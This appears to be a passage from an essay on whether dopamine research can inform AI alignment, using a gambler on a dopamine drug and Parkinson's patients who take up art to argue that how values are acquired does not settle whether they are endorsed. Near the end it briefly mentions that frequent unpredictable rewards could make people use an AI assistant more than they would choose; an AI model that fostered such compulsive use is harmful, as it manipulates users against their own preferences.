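Dopamine research could still help alignment by providing evidence about how people acquire their values, even if it can't reveal which values they endorse. The gambler's case supports this. Knowing that his interest in gambling began with a drug that acts on dopamine receptors is a good reason to doubt that the interest reflects what he cares about, and to ask him before helping him find a casino. Without any theory of dopamine, an observer would have less reason to connect the drug to his gambling.

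But how a person acquired a value doesn't determine whether they should keep it. Some patients with Parkinson's disease begin to paint, sculpt or write after starting dopamine drugs, as Inzelberg described in a 2013 review, and some treasure their new work. A patient who takes up painting and one who takes up gambling may have acquired their interests through the same mechanism, but they differ in what they think of those interests and how the interests fit with the rest of their lives. The endorsement objection therefore applies here too, and evidence about dopamine doesn't resolve it.

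Dopamine recordings also can't currently show as much as the reply suggests. Because prediction errors shrink with learning, a person who came to care about honesty as a child might show no unusual signal when telling the truth at forty. Researchers would have needed to record the person's dopamine decades earlier. And if Millidge is right that people acquire many of their values by learning concepts from language, they may have acquired some of them without any reward that an observer could identify.

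The research is more useful for predicting which new attachments a person is likely to form, and under what conditions. A doctor can use it to foresee that a patient starting an agonist may develop a compulsion. The designer of an AI assistant can use it to foresee that frequent unpredictable rewards may make people want to use the assistant more than they would choose to. Neither prediction requires measuring dopamine in the person. For the gambler, the date of the prescription and a conversation about how he feels would be more informative than recordings from his striatum.
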